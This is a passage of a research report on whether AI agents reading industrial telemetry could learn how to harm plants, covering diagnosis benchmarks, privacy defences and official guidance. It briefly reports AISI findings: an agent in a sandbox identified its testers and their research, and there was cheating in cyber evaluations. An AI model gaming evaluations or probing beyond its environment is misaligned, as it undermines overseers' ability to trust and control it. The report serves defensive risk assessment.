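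### OpenRCA and its successors

*OpenRCA* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) contains 335 failures from a telecom database, a bank and an online market, with more than 68 GB of telemetry. For each task, the AI system gets a half-hour window and the number of failures in it. It must identify which component failed first, when or why it failed, or some combination of these. An answer scores one point if every requested element is correct and zero otherwise.

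The best system in 2025 solved 38 of the failures (11.34%). It was Claude 3.5 running inside an agent that wrote and ran its own analysis code. When the researchers put a sample of the telemetry straight into the prompt, Claude 3.5 solved only 5.37%, even though engineers had picked out 53 useful kinds of measurement from 1,263.

OpenRCA is easier than real work in some ways. The prompt lists every possible component and reason. For the bank, there are 14 components and 8 reasons, so a random guess would name the right component one time in 14, and both the right component and reason one time in 112. Three engineers also removed failures whose cause they couldn't find in the telemetry, whereas an agent on a real system may face failures whose cause the telemetry doesn't show.

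Scores have since risen quickly. *From General Agents to RCA Experts* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested Codex, OpenAI's general-purpose coding agent, without preparing it for this kind of work. Codex solved 44.9% of OpenRCA tasks with the model GPT-5.5 and 46.1% with GLM-5.2. The specialized agent from the original study reached 31.8% with GPT-5.5, nearly three times its score with Claude 3.5, so much of the improvement seems to come from better models.

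Scores are much higher on a newer benchmark, RCAtlas. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces the benchmark, which contains 90 failures from eight public datasets. An AI system names up to five suspects for each failure, and the main score is how often its first suspect is right. Random guessing scores 5.5%. The best method without a language model, which looks for the metric that has risen furthest above its normal range, scores 38.9%. Codex with GPT-6.1 Sol scored 88.9%, taking under five minutes and costing about 26 cents per failure. A cheaper model scored 68.9% for less than a cent per failure, so the cost of analysis is unlikely to deter an intruder who has already stolen the data.

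Bi and colleagues could not afford to test some of the most capable models, so 88.9% may underestimate what AI systems can do on this benchmark. But they also excluded failures that left no detectable evidence, so the score doesn't measure how well AI systems diagnose faults that the telemetry doesn't show.

AI systems do much worse on a third benchmark, Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026). It has 59 incidents in Kubernetes, a widely used system for running services across many computers. An agent searches a saved snapshot of each incident and must list all of its independent causes. It scores zero if it misses any, and otherwise its score is the share of its list that is correct. For example, an agent that lists both true causes of an incident and two components that didn't cause it scores 50%. The best model scored 47% at the launch in May 2026. By late November, GPT-5.6 Sol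 led with 56.2%, according to Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark*.

| Benchmark | Failures | What the AI system must name | Rule for scoring | Score in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRCA | 335 | Component, time, reason or a combination | All or nothing | 46.1% for Codex without preparation |
| RCAtlas | 90 | Up to five suspects, in order | First suspect must be right | 88.9% |
| ITBench-AA | 59 | Every independent cause | Zero for a missing cause, less credit for wrong extras | 56.2% |

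These scores are not comparable, because an answer that earns full credit on RCAtlas would earn nothing on ITBench-AA if it missed a second cause. Some of ITBench-AA's deductions are also debatable. Researchers caused some of the incidents with fault-injection software, and agents lose points for listing this software as a cause, even though it did start those incidents.

### What a correct diagnosis proves

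An agent can name the right component without understanding how the failure spread. *A Multi-Dataset Benchmark for Evaluating LLM Agents in Microservice Failure Diagnosis* (2026) warns that checking only the final answer cannot distinguish reasoning from "keyword luck". Its benchmark of 400 faults therefore also scores the evidence an agent consulted.

Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fault Localization*, measured this gap in 5,000 investigations of 500 failures. They drew the failures from a set of 1,430 introduced by *Rethinking the Evaluation of Microservice RCA with a Fault Propagation-Aware Benchmark* (2025), which had found that earlier benchmarks were too simple and might overstate how well diagnosis methods work. For each failure, Lu and colleagues worked out the true path from the faulty service to the one that raised the alarm. They then asked each agent for its own version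 of the path and compared the links:

Edge F1 = 2 × (links in both versions) / (links the agent claimed + true links)

Suppose a fault spreads from a database to orders, from orders to payments and from payments to the website. An agent correctly blames the database and lists all four services, but claims that the fault spread directly from the database to the website and separately from orders to payments. One of its two claimed links is true, and there are three true links in total, so its score for the links is 2 × 1 / (2 + 3) = 0.4. Its score for the services, calculated the same way, is a perfect 1.

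The best agent, which used Claude Sonnet 4.6, named the right service in 90.0% of failures. In those cases, its average edge score, which measures how well it identified the links through which the fault spread, was only 0.67. With a weaker model, Qwen 3.5, the same agent named the right service less often, in 79.2% of failures, but when it did, it identified the links about as well, with an average score of 0.66.

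Lu and colleagues also studied 154 wrong diagnoses by these two versions of the agent. In 86% of Sonnet's failures, the agent misread which side of a call a measurement described and so reversed the direction of the fault. This was Sonnet's most common error, and it is similar to concluding from the heated room's log that heat cools the room. In 30% of Sonnet's failures and 44.2% of Qwen's, the agent took silence or missing data as a sign of health.

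An edge score of 0.67 might be enough for someone who wants to do harm. An agent that correctly concludes that the website failed because the database was unreachable has learned of a dependency that will probably still exist next month. It can tell that the database matters without knowing the system's other dependencies.

But diagnosis means finding the cause of a failure that has already happened, while planning a harmful action requires predicting its effects before it is taken. In many of these benchmarks, researchers or challenge organizers broke a component on purpose, so the telemetry already contains the effects of someone else's intervention. A high score shows that an agent can interpret a recorded intervention, but not that it could work out an intervention's effects from months of uneventful data. The causal hierarchy theorem rules that out unless the agent also has other knowledge.

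### What agents add to older tools

Older methods for finding causes usually use only numerical data. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (Gopal and Krishnan, 2026) tested four standard causal discovery methods, which infer a diagram of causes from measurements, on part of OpenRCA. All four did worse than a simple rule that picks the components with the largest anomalies as the cause, even though the researchers had specified which type of data to search. A half-hour window contains only about 30 readings of each measurement, and a fault can spread through several services between readings.

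Language models have read about databases, disks and networks, so they can guess at a mechanism that 30 readings alone could never establish. They also need to know the particular system. Huang and colleagues describe a failure in which an agent blamed one computer's network-error counter because that counter had jumped the most, although it was always noisy when the system was busy. The true cause was an overloaded processor elsewhere, whose reading had changed only slightly, from almost nothing.

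Gopal and Krishnan measured how much such knowledge helps. They extracted the unusual readings from each failure in advance, then gave GPT-5.2 the same evidence with different sets of rules for telling faults apart. The failures came from one of two deployments of the online market. Both deployments have the same layout and types of fault.

| Rules that GPT-5.2 received | Failures solved completely |
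|---|---|
| None | 14.10% |
| Rules a model wrote from the names of faults and measurements alone | 19.23% |
| Rules the researchers wrote with an AI assistant after inspecting past failures | 24.36% |
| Rules that software extracted from past failures on the other deployment | 35.90% |

The last set of rules raised the number of solved failures from 11 to 28. The software that wrote them needed the correct diagnosis of each past failure, which is included in an archive of finished investigations but not in raw telemetry. The rules also worked on a deployment they were not derived from, so an owner who gives an agent the fault history of one plant might reveal something about all their similar plants. But the result comes from a single benchmark, and the two deployments were unusually alike.

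Huang and colleagues built software that collects such lessons automatically as an agent works. It raised the agent's average accuracy across four models from 36.1% to 59.0%. They also describe how a human engineer at a cloud company learned one of these lessons. On 15 June, the number of active database sessions fell from 391 to 52. The engineer blamed the database, but fixing it changed nothing. The cause was an overloaded processor in another component, and the engineer noted that the session count was unreliable. Six days later, the engineer used that note to solve a similar fault quickly.

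The engineer in that story learned that the database was not the cause by repairing it and seeing no improvement, which was an intervention rather than observation. But once the engineer had written down the result, anyone with read access could learn it. The archive of past investigations that the Kiro agent consults may contain many such results.

Agents can also combine different kinds of records. In one failure from RCAtlas, an online shop's inventory service became unreachable. It reported no errors because nothing was reaching it, but the shopping-cart service that depended on it reported many. The method that looks for rising metrics ranked the fall in the inventory service's traffic near the bottom of its list. A specialized AI agent whose fixed procedure never opened the logs identified the cart service as the cause. An agent that could choose its own queries found refused connections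 to the inventory service in the logs. It then checked that service's traffic, saw that it had dropped from about 1,450 requests a minute to none, and correctly identified the inventory service as the cause.

The log in this example almost revealed the answer by naming the inventory service. A chemical plant's temperature readings contain nothing so explicit, which is one reason to be cautious about applying these scores to OT. Even in RCAtlas, failures with more kinds of data were not easier to diagnose. An agent that queried the data with database commands solved 95.6% of the failures that came with metrics alone and 60.1% of those with metrics, traces, logs and system events. The two groups came from different datasets, and the first has only ten failures, so the comparison doesn't show that the extra data made diagnosis harder.

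An agent can also piece together facts that nobody meant to give it. In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute described running an open-source agent called OpenClaw inside a sandbox, a closed environment for testing software. Despite the institute's initial precautions, the agent identified the organization by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research. The agent learned about people and events rather than how a machine responds, but the results show how much an agent can learn from small pieces of information in its environment.

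Spending longer on a diagnosis seems to improve it less than one might expect. On ITBench-AA, GPT-5.5 averaged 31 turns and scored 46%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 83 turns and scored 30%. Lu and colleagues found that failed investigations ran longer than successful ones, though this may be because hard cases take longer and fail more often. In the RCAtlas comparisons that Bi and colleagues examined closely, having a model reason more improved accuracy by only 2 to 4 percentage points and took 1.5 to 4 times as long.

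In simulated cyberattacks, by contrast, AISI found that models kept making progress as it let them process more text, up to the 100 million tokens it tested. The difference may be that an attacking agent can try something and learn from the response. An agent reading a saved record eventually runs out of new information.

### Accurate forecasts without a mechanism

Time-series foundation models are AI systems that train on a large and varied collection of numerical measurements. They then forecast a series they have never seen, using only its recent past. A model that could predict an unfamiliar machine's measurements this way might seem to have learned how the machine behaves.

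*Context parroting* (2025) found that a method that only copies earlier readings was more accurate than leading foundation models at predicting dynamical systems, which are systems whose state changes over time according to fixed rules. Given the readings 2, 5, 9, 4, 2, 5, the method finds the earlier 2, 5 and predicts that 9, 4 will follow again. According to the paper, a model that can't beat this method has arguably failed to learn the underlying physics.

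Copying past readings gives forecasts that are too low when the baseline drifts steadily upward, and newer foundation models handle this drift better. Copying also can't predict a kind of behavior that the record has never shown, which is a more serious limit for anyone who wants to know how a plant fails. But it may be enough for someone who only wants to hide interference, like the attacker who replayed old readings while draining the laboratory water tank.

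*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa et al., 2025) proposes a test of whether a model has learned a mechanism. Its "inductive bias probe" gives a trained model a small amount of data about a new task and examines how the model fills in the rest. Many different answers would fit so little data, so the model's answer reveals its assumptions. For instance, a model that has learned Newton's mechanics from the orbits of planets should extrapolate to forces that follow Newton's law of gravity.

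The model trained on orbits predicted the planets' paths well but did not extrapolate in that way. In the board game Othello, models tended to treat positions as alike if they allowed the same next moves, even when the pieces were arranged differently. This is enough to predict a legal move but not to reconstruct the board. The two heated rooms present the same difficulty because they behave identically under a thermostat.

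Models that did better on the probe also did better after further training on tasks that relied on the underlying mechanism. A failed probe is weaker evidence about language-model agents, because an agent doesn't have to discover Newton's laws from a list of positions. It already has them from textbooks, and can write a simulation and fit it to the data. How well this would work for an industrial process depends on whether the agent chooses the right equations.

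### Learning from other people's experiments

A system that has only observed might still learn how to experiment. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023), Lampinen and colleagues trained agents to imitate records of an expert who experimented to find out what caused what and then used the answer. The agents chose no actions during training. When later allowed to act, they could run their own experiments and use the results, including for causal relationships that had not appeared in training. Language models could also learn such strategies from examples, particularly when the examples came with explanations.

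This is compatible with the causal hierarchy theorem, because the agents learned a general method from passive records but still had to intervene to learn the facts about a new situation. Lampinen and colleagues add that active learning can be much more effective than passive learning. They also note that their tests used simplified environments, so the results suggest only that passive learning of such a method would be possible in principle in more realistic ones.

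An agent with read-only access could know which experiment would settle a question but be unable to run it. It can instead search the logs for a time when an operator made the same change, or recommend the test to an engineer, which is normal and useful for a diagnostic agent. If it recommends the test, the owner's decision about what to approve matters as much as the agent's permissions.

### A simulated industrial network

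AISI has tested AI agents on Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system. It is one of the institute's cyber ranges, practice networks where an agent with some initial access tries to complete a multi-step attack. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did not finish the range when AISI first tested it. The model got stuck in the parts that resemble an ordinary office network, so the institute cautioned that the result did not necessarily show a weakness at industrial attacks.

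In later tests, the model became the first to complete all seven steps, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. It also completed a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network in 6 of 10 attempts.

The agents in these tests could send a command, see what happened and try another, so their success doesn't measure how much they could have learned by reading alone. In July 2026 AISI also reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so completing a range is weaker evidence that an agent understood it.

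The figure of 3 in 10 is probably also out of date. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a February 2026 estimate that the length of cyber tasks AI models could complete had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded that trend.

### How much of the path the tests cover

None of these tests covers the whole path from read-only telemetry to a valid prediction of a harmful intervention.

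| Type of test | What the AI system has to do | Can it act? | What the test leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root-cause benchmarks | Explain a failure that has happened | No | Predicting the effect of a new action |
| Forecasting tests | Predict the next readings | No | What happens if someone interferes |
| Inductive bias probe | Extrapolate from a few examples | No | An unfamiliar plant with unknown equations |
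| Passive learning of strategies | Experiment in a new situation | Yes, after training | Drawing conclusions without experimenting |
| Cooling Tower | Complete a simulated attack | Yes | Learning by reading alone |

The root-cause benchmarks come closest to testing this hazard, since their agents only read and analyze. A fuller test would have to ask an agent to predict the effect of a change that nobody made during the recorded period, then compare the prediction with what happens in a simulator of the same system. It would also need a second agent to answer the same questions without the telemetry. Any engineer can predict that a pump will overheat if its cooling stops, so a correct answer to that question would not show whether letting an agent read the pump's data is dangerous.

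## Experiments on coarser, delayed, noisy and withheld data

An owner can limit what an agent can learn from a system's data without cutting off access. The owner might release hourly totals instead of readings every second, add together readings from several machines, hold the data back for a day, add random noise or leave out some signals. Each change makes the data less useful to an intruder who steals them, and usually to the engineer or agent who needs them. Researchers have measured these effects mostly on household electricity meters and simulated power grids, so the results may not apply to a factory.

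### Longer intervals between readings

Software that looks for appliances in a home's electricity use usually starts by finding sudden jumps. *Influence of Data Granularity on Smart Meter Privacy* (Eibl and Engel, 2015) found that such software detects an appliance less often once the interval between readings exceeds half the time the appliance stays on. An oven that runs for an hour becomes harder to detect when readings are more than 30 minutes apart, and a kettle that boils for three minutes becomes harder to detect when they are more than 90 seconds apart. According to *Influence of data granularity on nonintrusive appliance load monitoring* (2014), software can still estimate the size of a jump fairly reliably even when it misses many of the jumps in coarser data.

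Lasting characteristics are harder to hide than brief events. *The Impact of Temporal Granularity on Socio-Demographic Inference from Household Load Profiles* (Radovanovic, Schirl and colleagues, 2026) uses a year of readings from 1,208 suburban homes in Austria with usable data. The researchers trained classifiers on homes with known characteristics, then tested them on one week of readings from a home not used in training. The classifiers had to judge eight characteristics, such as whether the home was large or had a heat pump. A score of 0 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

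With readings every 15 minutes, the best classifier scored about 0.65 for large homes, apartments and heat pumps. It still scored about 0.36 with the coarsest data, a single total for the whole week. A swimming pool, which is detected from how its owners use it, was much harder to identify in coarse data than a large home.

Scores barely changed as the interval between readings grew from 15 minutes to an hour, fell for most characteristics between two hours and a day, and barely changed again up to a week. Switching from 15-minute to hourly readings would therefore have given an owner almost no extra protection, and switching from daily to weekly totals would have lost detail for little extra protection.

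These were fairly modern learning methods, but the most elaborate one had no clear advantage. Features that a neural network extracted from the readings worked about as well as 35 features chosen by hand. The classifiers needed labelled examples from similar homes, and an intruder might not have comparable examples for an unusual plant.

The heated room shows what a plant's data might still reveal after averaging. If someone raises the setpoint by one degree and leaves it there, then without noise the room settles 0.67 degrees warmer and the heater runs 0.13 units higher. Weekly averages from before and after the change would show both numbers. Dividing the first by the second gives the heater's eventual effect, 5 degrees of warming per unit of heat, which someone watching the undisturbed thermostat could misjudge by a factor of four. The averages would hide only how quickly the room responds.

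Coarser data are also less useful to legitimate users. Radovanovic and colleagues note that monthly totals are enough for billing but not for forecasting a household's hourly demand. Varenhorst (2024) tested coarser data in demand-side management, which shifts electricity use to better times, and found that performance fell by 15% in one setting.

### Adding several sources together

An owner can combine readings across sources instead of over time, so that an energy company sees only the total for a group of homes. The Energy Networks Association, a United Kingdom industry body, concluded that groups of two homes gave customers enough privacy. *Two Is Not Enough* (Buescher, Boukoros and colleagues, 2017) tested that conclusion on data from more than 700 households.

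They set up the test as a game. An adversary knows the electricity use of two homes and receives the total for a group that contains one of them. It has to say which one. The researchers measured its advantage over random guessing:

advantage = | P(says home A when A is in the group) − P(says home A when B is in the group) |

An adversary who guesses at random has an advantage of 0, and one who is always right has an advantage of 1. With readings every 15 minutes and groups of 20 homes, the adversary's average advantage was 0.5, meaning it picked the right home about three times in four. In groups of two, it succeeded more than 80% of the time. The researchers could also detect single appliances in groups of up to 10 homes.

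The adversary in this game starts out knowing a great deal. Buescher and colleagues argue that an energy company may know almost as much, because it already has past bills and readings. An agent with a plant's maintenance history might be in a similar position. If the owner released only the total power use of 20 pumps, for example, the agent might still detect a pattern it already knew from one of them.

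Adding sources together can hide the behavior of a single pump, but not the behavior all the pumps share. If 20 identical pumps start together, their total response is 20 times that of one pump.

### Releasing data late

Delaying the release of a log does not change its contents. If the heated room's log came out a month late, its inputs and temperatures would still give a = 0.9 and b = 0.5. This follows from the arithmetic of model fitting, not from an experiment. A delay would keep an observer from learning the plant's current behavior only if the plant changed in the meantime, and much industrial equipment stays the same for years.

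Delay is more useful for protecting facts that soon go out of date, such as which backup pump is under repair today. Delayed telemetry would lose most of its value to an intruder who wanted to time an action.

How much delayed data limits an agent depends on its task. The Kiro team's agent finished its diagnosis in less than 14 minutes, so an hour's delay would have made the agent useless for that alarm. An agent that predicts bearing wear over several months could probably work with yesterday's readings.

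### Differential privacy and grid data

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee about how much a release of data can reveal about any one item in it. To provide it, a program adds random noise before the release. Let D and D′ be two sets of data that differ in only one item, by no more than an amount α. The program M satisfies the guarantee if, for every such pair and every set of possible results O,

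P(M(D) is in O) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) is in O)

A smaller ε gives stronger protection. When ε is 1, no result can be more than about 2.7 times as likely with one set of data as with the other, so someone who sees the result learns little about which set is real. The usual method adds noise from a Laplace distribution (a bell-like curve with a sharp peak) of width α/ε, so halving ε doubles the noise.

In *Differential Privacy for Power Grid Obfuscation*, Fioretto, Mak and Van Hentenryck (2019) wanted to release realistic grid models for research without revealing the electrical properties of individual lines. Adding noise alone often made the models unusable, because the altered grid could no longer carry the power its customers needed. They set the privacy parameter ε to 1 and made 100 noisy versions of each of four standard test grids at each noise level.

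| Connection points in the grid | Usable versions, α = 0.001 | Usable versions, α = 0.01 | Usable versions, α = 0.1 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 100% | 80% | 0% |
| 39 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 57 | 100% | 61% | 0% |
| 118 | 100% | 47% | 0% |

The researchers therefore added a second step that adjusts the noisy values until the grid works again and costs close to the original amount to run, within 1% at the stricter of two settings. This doesn't weaken the guarantee, because the step makes no further use of the secret line values. It produced a usable grid in all but one case.

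They then simulated attackers who could all disable the same share of a grid's lines. One chose lines at random, another used the released data, and another used the real data. The attacker with the real data did by far the most damage, and with enough lines disabled, operators could restore almost none of the supply. With more noise in the released data, the attacker using it did little more damage than the one choosing at random.

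The attackers had equal means of disruption but unequal knowledge, which is close to the comparison missing from most of the attack simulations. This is good evidence that knowledge can greatly increase the harm an action does. But the knowledge was engineering configuration data describing the grid's lines, so the result doesn't show that telemetry would have helped as much.

### What the guarantee leaves visible

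The protection weakened when Fioretto and colleagues made the released grid more realistic by requiring it to match the real grid's running costs at several moments with different demand, instead of only one. Matching four moments changed the results little, but matching all 31 let the attacker who used the released data do more damage. With seven or more moments, that attacker chose, on average, up to 90% of the same lines as the attacker with the real data.

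The formal guarantee was the same throughout. It limits what anyone can learn about the exact properties of one line, but an attacker may only need to know which lines matter most. A model that reproduces the grid's behavior under many conditions will tend to reveal which lines those are.

In *Differentially Private Obfuscation of Power Grid Dynamics*, Wu and Dvorkin (2026) release a model of a power grid that hides properties such as each generator's inertia. They deliberately preserve how the grid's frequency responds to disturbances, so that engineers can use the model to study blackouts. At their strongest privacy setting, ε = 0.5, they added noise with a width of 6 to a generator's inertia, which had a true value of 10.

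In a simulated grid with 30 connection points, noise alone made the model's frequency wrong by about 0.012 Hz. After Wu and Dvorkin adjusted the model to match one public record of a disturbance, the average error over ten other disturbances fell to about 0.004 Hz. The predictions were somewhat worse for disturbances unlike the one in the public record.

Wu and Dvorkin treat an accurate prediction of the grid's response as a success, but it also means that an observer has learned a model of the system, which is what a worried owner wants to prevent, even though nobody can read the individual generators' properties from that model.

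Differential privacy was designed to protect one person's record while keeping population statistics accurate. It can conceal one household's habits among thousands because each household has little effect on the total. A plant's response to a disturbance can't be concealed this way, because almost every reading from the plant contains some information about that response.

Repeated releases also weaken the guarantee because their ε values add up. If an owner published a new noisy copy of the same line data every day at ε = 0.1, the total after a year would be 36.5, and the guarantee would offer practically no protection.

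### Fisher information and the price of hiding parameters

Fisher information measures how much a record can reveal about an unknown number, such as a in the heated room. *Regret Lower Bounds for Learning Linear Quadratic Gaussian Systems* (2022) describes it as a form of signal-to-noise ratio. If a watcher already knows b, and the random disturbances have a standard deviation of σ, the information about a is

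I = Σx² / σ²

where the sum covers all the recorded departures from the setpoint. The Cramér–Rao bound then limits the accuracy of every unbiased method, meaning one whose estimates are right on average:

standard deviation of the estimate ≥ 1 / √I

If the disturbances are typically 0.1 degrees and the log has 100 readings, typically half a degree from the setpoint, then Σx² is 25, I is 2,500, and no unbiased method can have a typical error below 0.02. With 400 readings the limit falls to 0.01. If b is also unknown and the thermostat runs as usual, the information about one combination of a and b is zero, so even an endless record couldn't separate them.

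Mao, He and colleagues (2024), in *Conditions for Parameter Unidentifiability of Linear ARX Systems for Enhancing Security*, used the bound to design a controller that keeps a passive observer's error above a chosen level by limiting how much the system's inputs and outputs vary. In a simulation where two outputs were meant to follow set paths, stronger hiding made the observer's estimates much worse but also made the outputs follow their paths less closely.

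They also proved that such protection can't last, because for any chosen level of error, an observer with a long enough record can do better. In the heated room, keeping the limit at 0.02 over 10,000 readings would require typical departures of only 0.05 degrees. No controller could keep them that small, since the disturbances alone move the room's temperature by 0.1 degrees at each reading.

Mao and colleagues also tried a small neural network on the hidden system, and it predicted the outputs less accurately with the protection than without it. This is a weak test because the network's two hidden layers had only 45 and 5 units. An observer with outside knowledge may be a bigger problem, since the bound applies only to methods that learn from the record alone.

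In *Parameter Privacy versus Control Performance*, Ziemann and Sandberg (2020) studied a controller that can hide a system's parameters by adding noise to mask the plant's state. The controller balances the Fisher information an adversary gains against the loss in control performance. Among linear controllers with added noise, they found that the best noise is Gaussian, with a size that depends on the plant's state. The rest of the control rule is the same as it would be without any concern for privacy.

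That is convenient for an owner who already has a well-tuned controller. But unlike noise added to a copy of the data, this noise disturbs real equipment, so the protection makes operation less steady. In the worst case considered, the adversary knows all the other inputs and outputs, but the noise has to stay secret. In the heated room, one recorded change to the heater's input was enough to reveal both a and b.

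*Optimal Unpredictable Control for Linear Systems* (2025) also adds noise to a system's inputs, but does so to stop an adversary from predicting future outputs, such as where a mobile robot will go next. Privacy can worsen control in other settings too. In *Directed Information as Privacy Measure in Cloud-based Control* (2017), an online service did well at steering a simulated client to a target when the client sent accurate positions, but poorly when it sent vague ones. *The Cost of Differential Privacy in Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games* (2026) proves that when several agents control a system together and their objectives are convex, adding noise for privacy never makes any of them better off.

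### Schemes against eavesdroppers

Some schemes try to mislead an eavesdropper while keeping the data useful to the intended receiver. *Remote State Estimation with Privacy Against Active Eavesdroppers* (Crimson, Kennedy and Quevedo, 2023) describes a sensor that sends estimates of a plant's state over a wireless network. Once the receiver detects an eavesdropper interfering with the network, the sensor sometimes sends noise that looks like a real estimate. It does so on a secret schedule shared with the receiver, so only the receiver knows which transmissions to ignore.

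The aim is to leave the eavesdropper worse off than if it had received nothing. Crimson and colleagues show that, with suitable settings, the eavesdropper's expected error is larger than the receiver's. The receiver's estimates also get worse, because each noise message replaces a useful one. Crimson and colleagues assume that the eavesdropper already knows the plant's model, so the scheme hides what the plant is doing now, but not how it responds.

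The scheme in *Wyner wiretap-like encoding scheme for cyber-physical systems* depends on the eavesdropper having a worse model of the plant than the owner has. The scheme randomly applies one of two commands to the plant. The owner's accurate model predicts a narrow range of outcomes for each command, so the owner can often tell which one the plant received. The eavesdropper's rougher model predicts wider ranges that overlap more. When the outcome falls where only the eavesdropper's ranges overlap, the owner and the plant share a random bit that the eavesdropper lacks, and they can use it to encrypt one bit of a message. A numerical example supports the method, but the owner would lose this advantage if a long record gave the eavesdropper an equally good model.

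Like ordinary encryption, neither scheme limits what an authorized agent, or an intruder using its account, can learn.

A second source of data can also weaken protection, because noise added to a transmitted reading hides nothing from an adversary with a separate sensor on the same equipment. *System Design Approach for Control of Differentially Private Dynamical Systems* (2024) provides separate designs for two kinds of adversary, one of whom listens to the communication channel. An owner may not know how much noise an eavesdropper faces. *To What Extent Can Inherent Communication Noise Guarantee Privacy* (2026) examines whether ordinary network noise gives enough protection, and in its model the amount of noise depends on where along the channel the eavesdropper is.

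### Withheld signals and missed faults

Leaving signals out is the simplest measure. Its effect on an observer depends on which signals the owner removes, as the simulated attacks on the power grid and the electric car showed.

The remaining data may also reveal some of what the owner removed. Engineers often simplify a grid model by eliminating some of its connection points while preserving the electrical behavior at the others. Wu and Dvorkin point out that in some networks the eliminated details can be recovered from the simplified model, so their method adds noise before the simplification.

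Experiments on privacy are much more common than experiments that reduce telemetry step by step and measure how much worse fault diagnosis becomes. But the theoretical paper *Maximizing Privacy in MIMO Cyber-Physical Systems Using the Chapman-Robbins Bound* (2020) notes that a designer may need to let some information leak to run diagnostics or detect attacks.

The tests of AI agents provide indirect evidence. The agents that Lu and colleagues studied often took missing data as a sign that a system was healthy, so if an owner withholds a signal without telling the agent, the agent may confidently give a wrong answer instead of reporting that it can't tell.

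Coarser readings could cause a similar problem. If Eibl and Engel's rule for appliances also holds for machines, a pump that stops and restarts within five minutes would be hard to find in 15-minute data. Months of the same data could still show how much power the plant needs at each level of production. Making all the telemetry coarser could therefore make brief faults much harder to diagnose while hiding little about the plant's lasting behavior.

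## Official guidance and permission designs for agents that read

Government agencies have published advice on operational technology (OT) data, on AI in OT and on AI agents, based mostly on their own judgment. Researchers have built software that controls what an agent may do, but they have tested it mainly against agents that do something harmful, not agents that learn too much.

### What the agencies advise

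The clearest official warning about reading comes from *Principles of operational technology cyber security*, which Australia's cybersecurity agency (ASD's ACSC) published in October 2024 with partners in eight other countries. Operational technology (OT) rarely changes, so someone who learns how a system is configured has time to build and test malware for it. The agencies write that in-depth knowledge of an OT system "may be likened to the concept of prepositioning", which in an office network means gaining a foothold long before an attack. An owner who finds that someone has copied the system's logic diagrams should therefore respond with much the same seriousness and urgency as if an intruder were still in the office network.

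The agencies rank engineering configuration data above process values such as voltage and pressure. Their example of configuration data is the fact that a particular address in a control system belongs to a circuit breaker, which may stay true for 20 years or more. They note that process values can also reveal how a control system works.

Official guidance advises owners to store operational technology (OT) data in few places and to find out who already has copies. Vendors, consultants and insurers may have some, and antivirus software may send files out of the network for analysis. Ideally, the owner gets an alert whenever someone views or copies the data, for example from a planted marker called a canary token. Such alerts are one of the few official measures aimed at reading itself. A diagnostic agent that opened the marked files every day would make the alerts useless, so the owner would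 have to put the markers where the agent has no reason to look.

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which CISA wrote with the Australian agency and other partners, applies similar thinking to AI. AI models need good sensor data, but the agencies warn that attackers can use a central collection of it "to create a more targeted engineering impact". They also warn that a model trained on process values may retain them in statistical form, so deleting the original log might leave some of its contents in the model. The agencies prefer that the plant push data out to the AI system, so the system has no persistent access to the plant's network.

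The Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) and its partners published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* in May 2026. The guidance, which is mostly about office IT, recommends limiting an agent to the exact resources, operations and time its task needs, widening its access in phases, and logging what information it retrieves. It also recommends separating roles such as "Orchestrator", "Reader" and "Actuator". It doesn't define these roles, but the names suggest that one agent plans, another reads and a third acts. Separating the roles could stop an agent that has read a malicious document from acting on it directly, but it would not limit how much the Reader learns.

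The same agencies advise organizations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this would rule out an agent that reads a power station's protection settings, and perhaps most diagnosis by agents in OT.

The agencies cite no experiments for these claims about reading. The comparison with prepositioning is an analogy, and the ranking of data fits what intruders have taken in known cases. In the agent guidance, the agencies concede that gaps in current evaluation methods make it "nearly impossible" to validate agents' security reliably. The advice on AI in OT is voluntary, and companies that sell OT security products, including Darktrace and Nozomi Networks, contributed to it.

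### What a one-way export stops

*Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, published in January 2026 by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and its partners, explains how to push data out of a plant. Every connection starts inside the plant. The plant's historian, a database that stores its readings over time, sends a copy to a second historian in a buffer zone between the plant and the office network, and office software queries that copy. If the risk is high, the owner can add a data diode, hardware that physically lets data pass in only one direction, so a wrong setting can't let data back into the plant.

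An agent that reads only the copy can't send a command to a controller through that link, even if someone hijacks the agent. It also can't overload a controller with queries or run experiments to learn how the plant behaves. The owner decides which signals leave the plant.

However, like a delay, a diode does not change what someone can learn from the data. Anyone who steals the copy gets the same readings without having to enter the plant's network. Someone could then use them to attack the plant by another route, such as logging in to the control room with stolen details.

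The British and American documents also differ in emphasis. NCSC recommends copying the historian, which may contain years of readings. CISA warns about collecting OT data in one place and prefers exporting only the features or summaries that the AI system needs. Copying everything protects the plant's controls but makes its past readings easier to steal. An owner can follow both documents by copying only selected data to the second historian.

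NCSC also recommends encrypting traffic at the plant's boundary so that attackers can't use it to learn how to affect the system. Encryption doesn't limit what an authorized agent can learn, because the agent receives the data decrypted.

### Grid rules and NIST's control on data mining

NERC sets binding reliability standards for the North American grid. One of them, CIP-011, requires utilities to identify and protect information that someone could use to break into important control systems or threaten their security. NERC's definition of this information includes collections of network addresses and the layout of a network, but not single items that are harmless on their own, such as a device name.

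NERC thus recognizes that harmless items can become sensitive when combined, a risk the Bell–LaPadula rules do not account for. But its examples are mostly security information and engineering configuration data, so a utility could reasonably conclude that a year of transformer temperatures falls outside the definition. Another standard, CIP-012, protects real-time monitoring data in transit between control centers, but it does not stop an agent from reading the data after it arrives.

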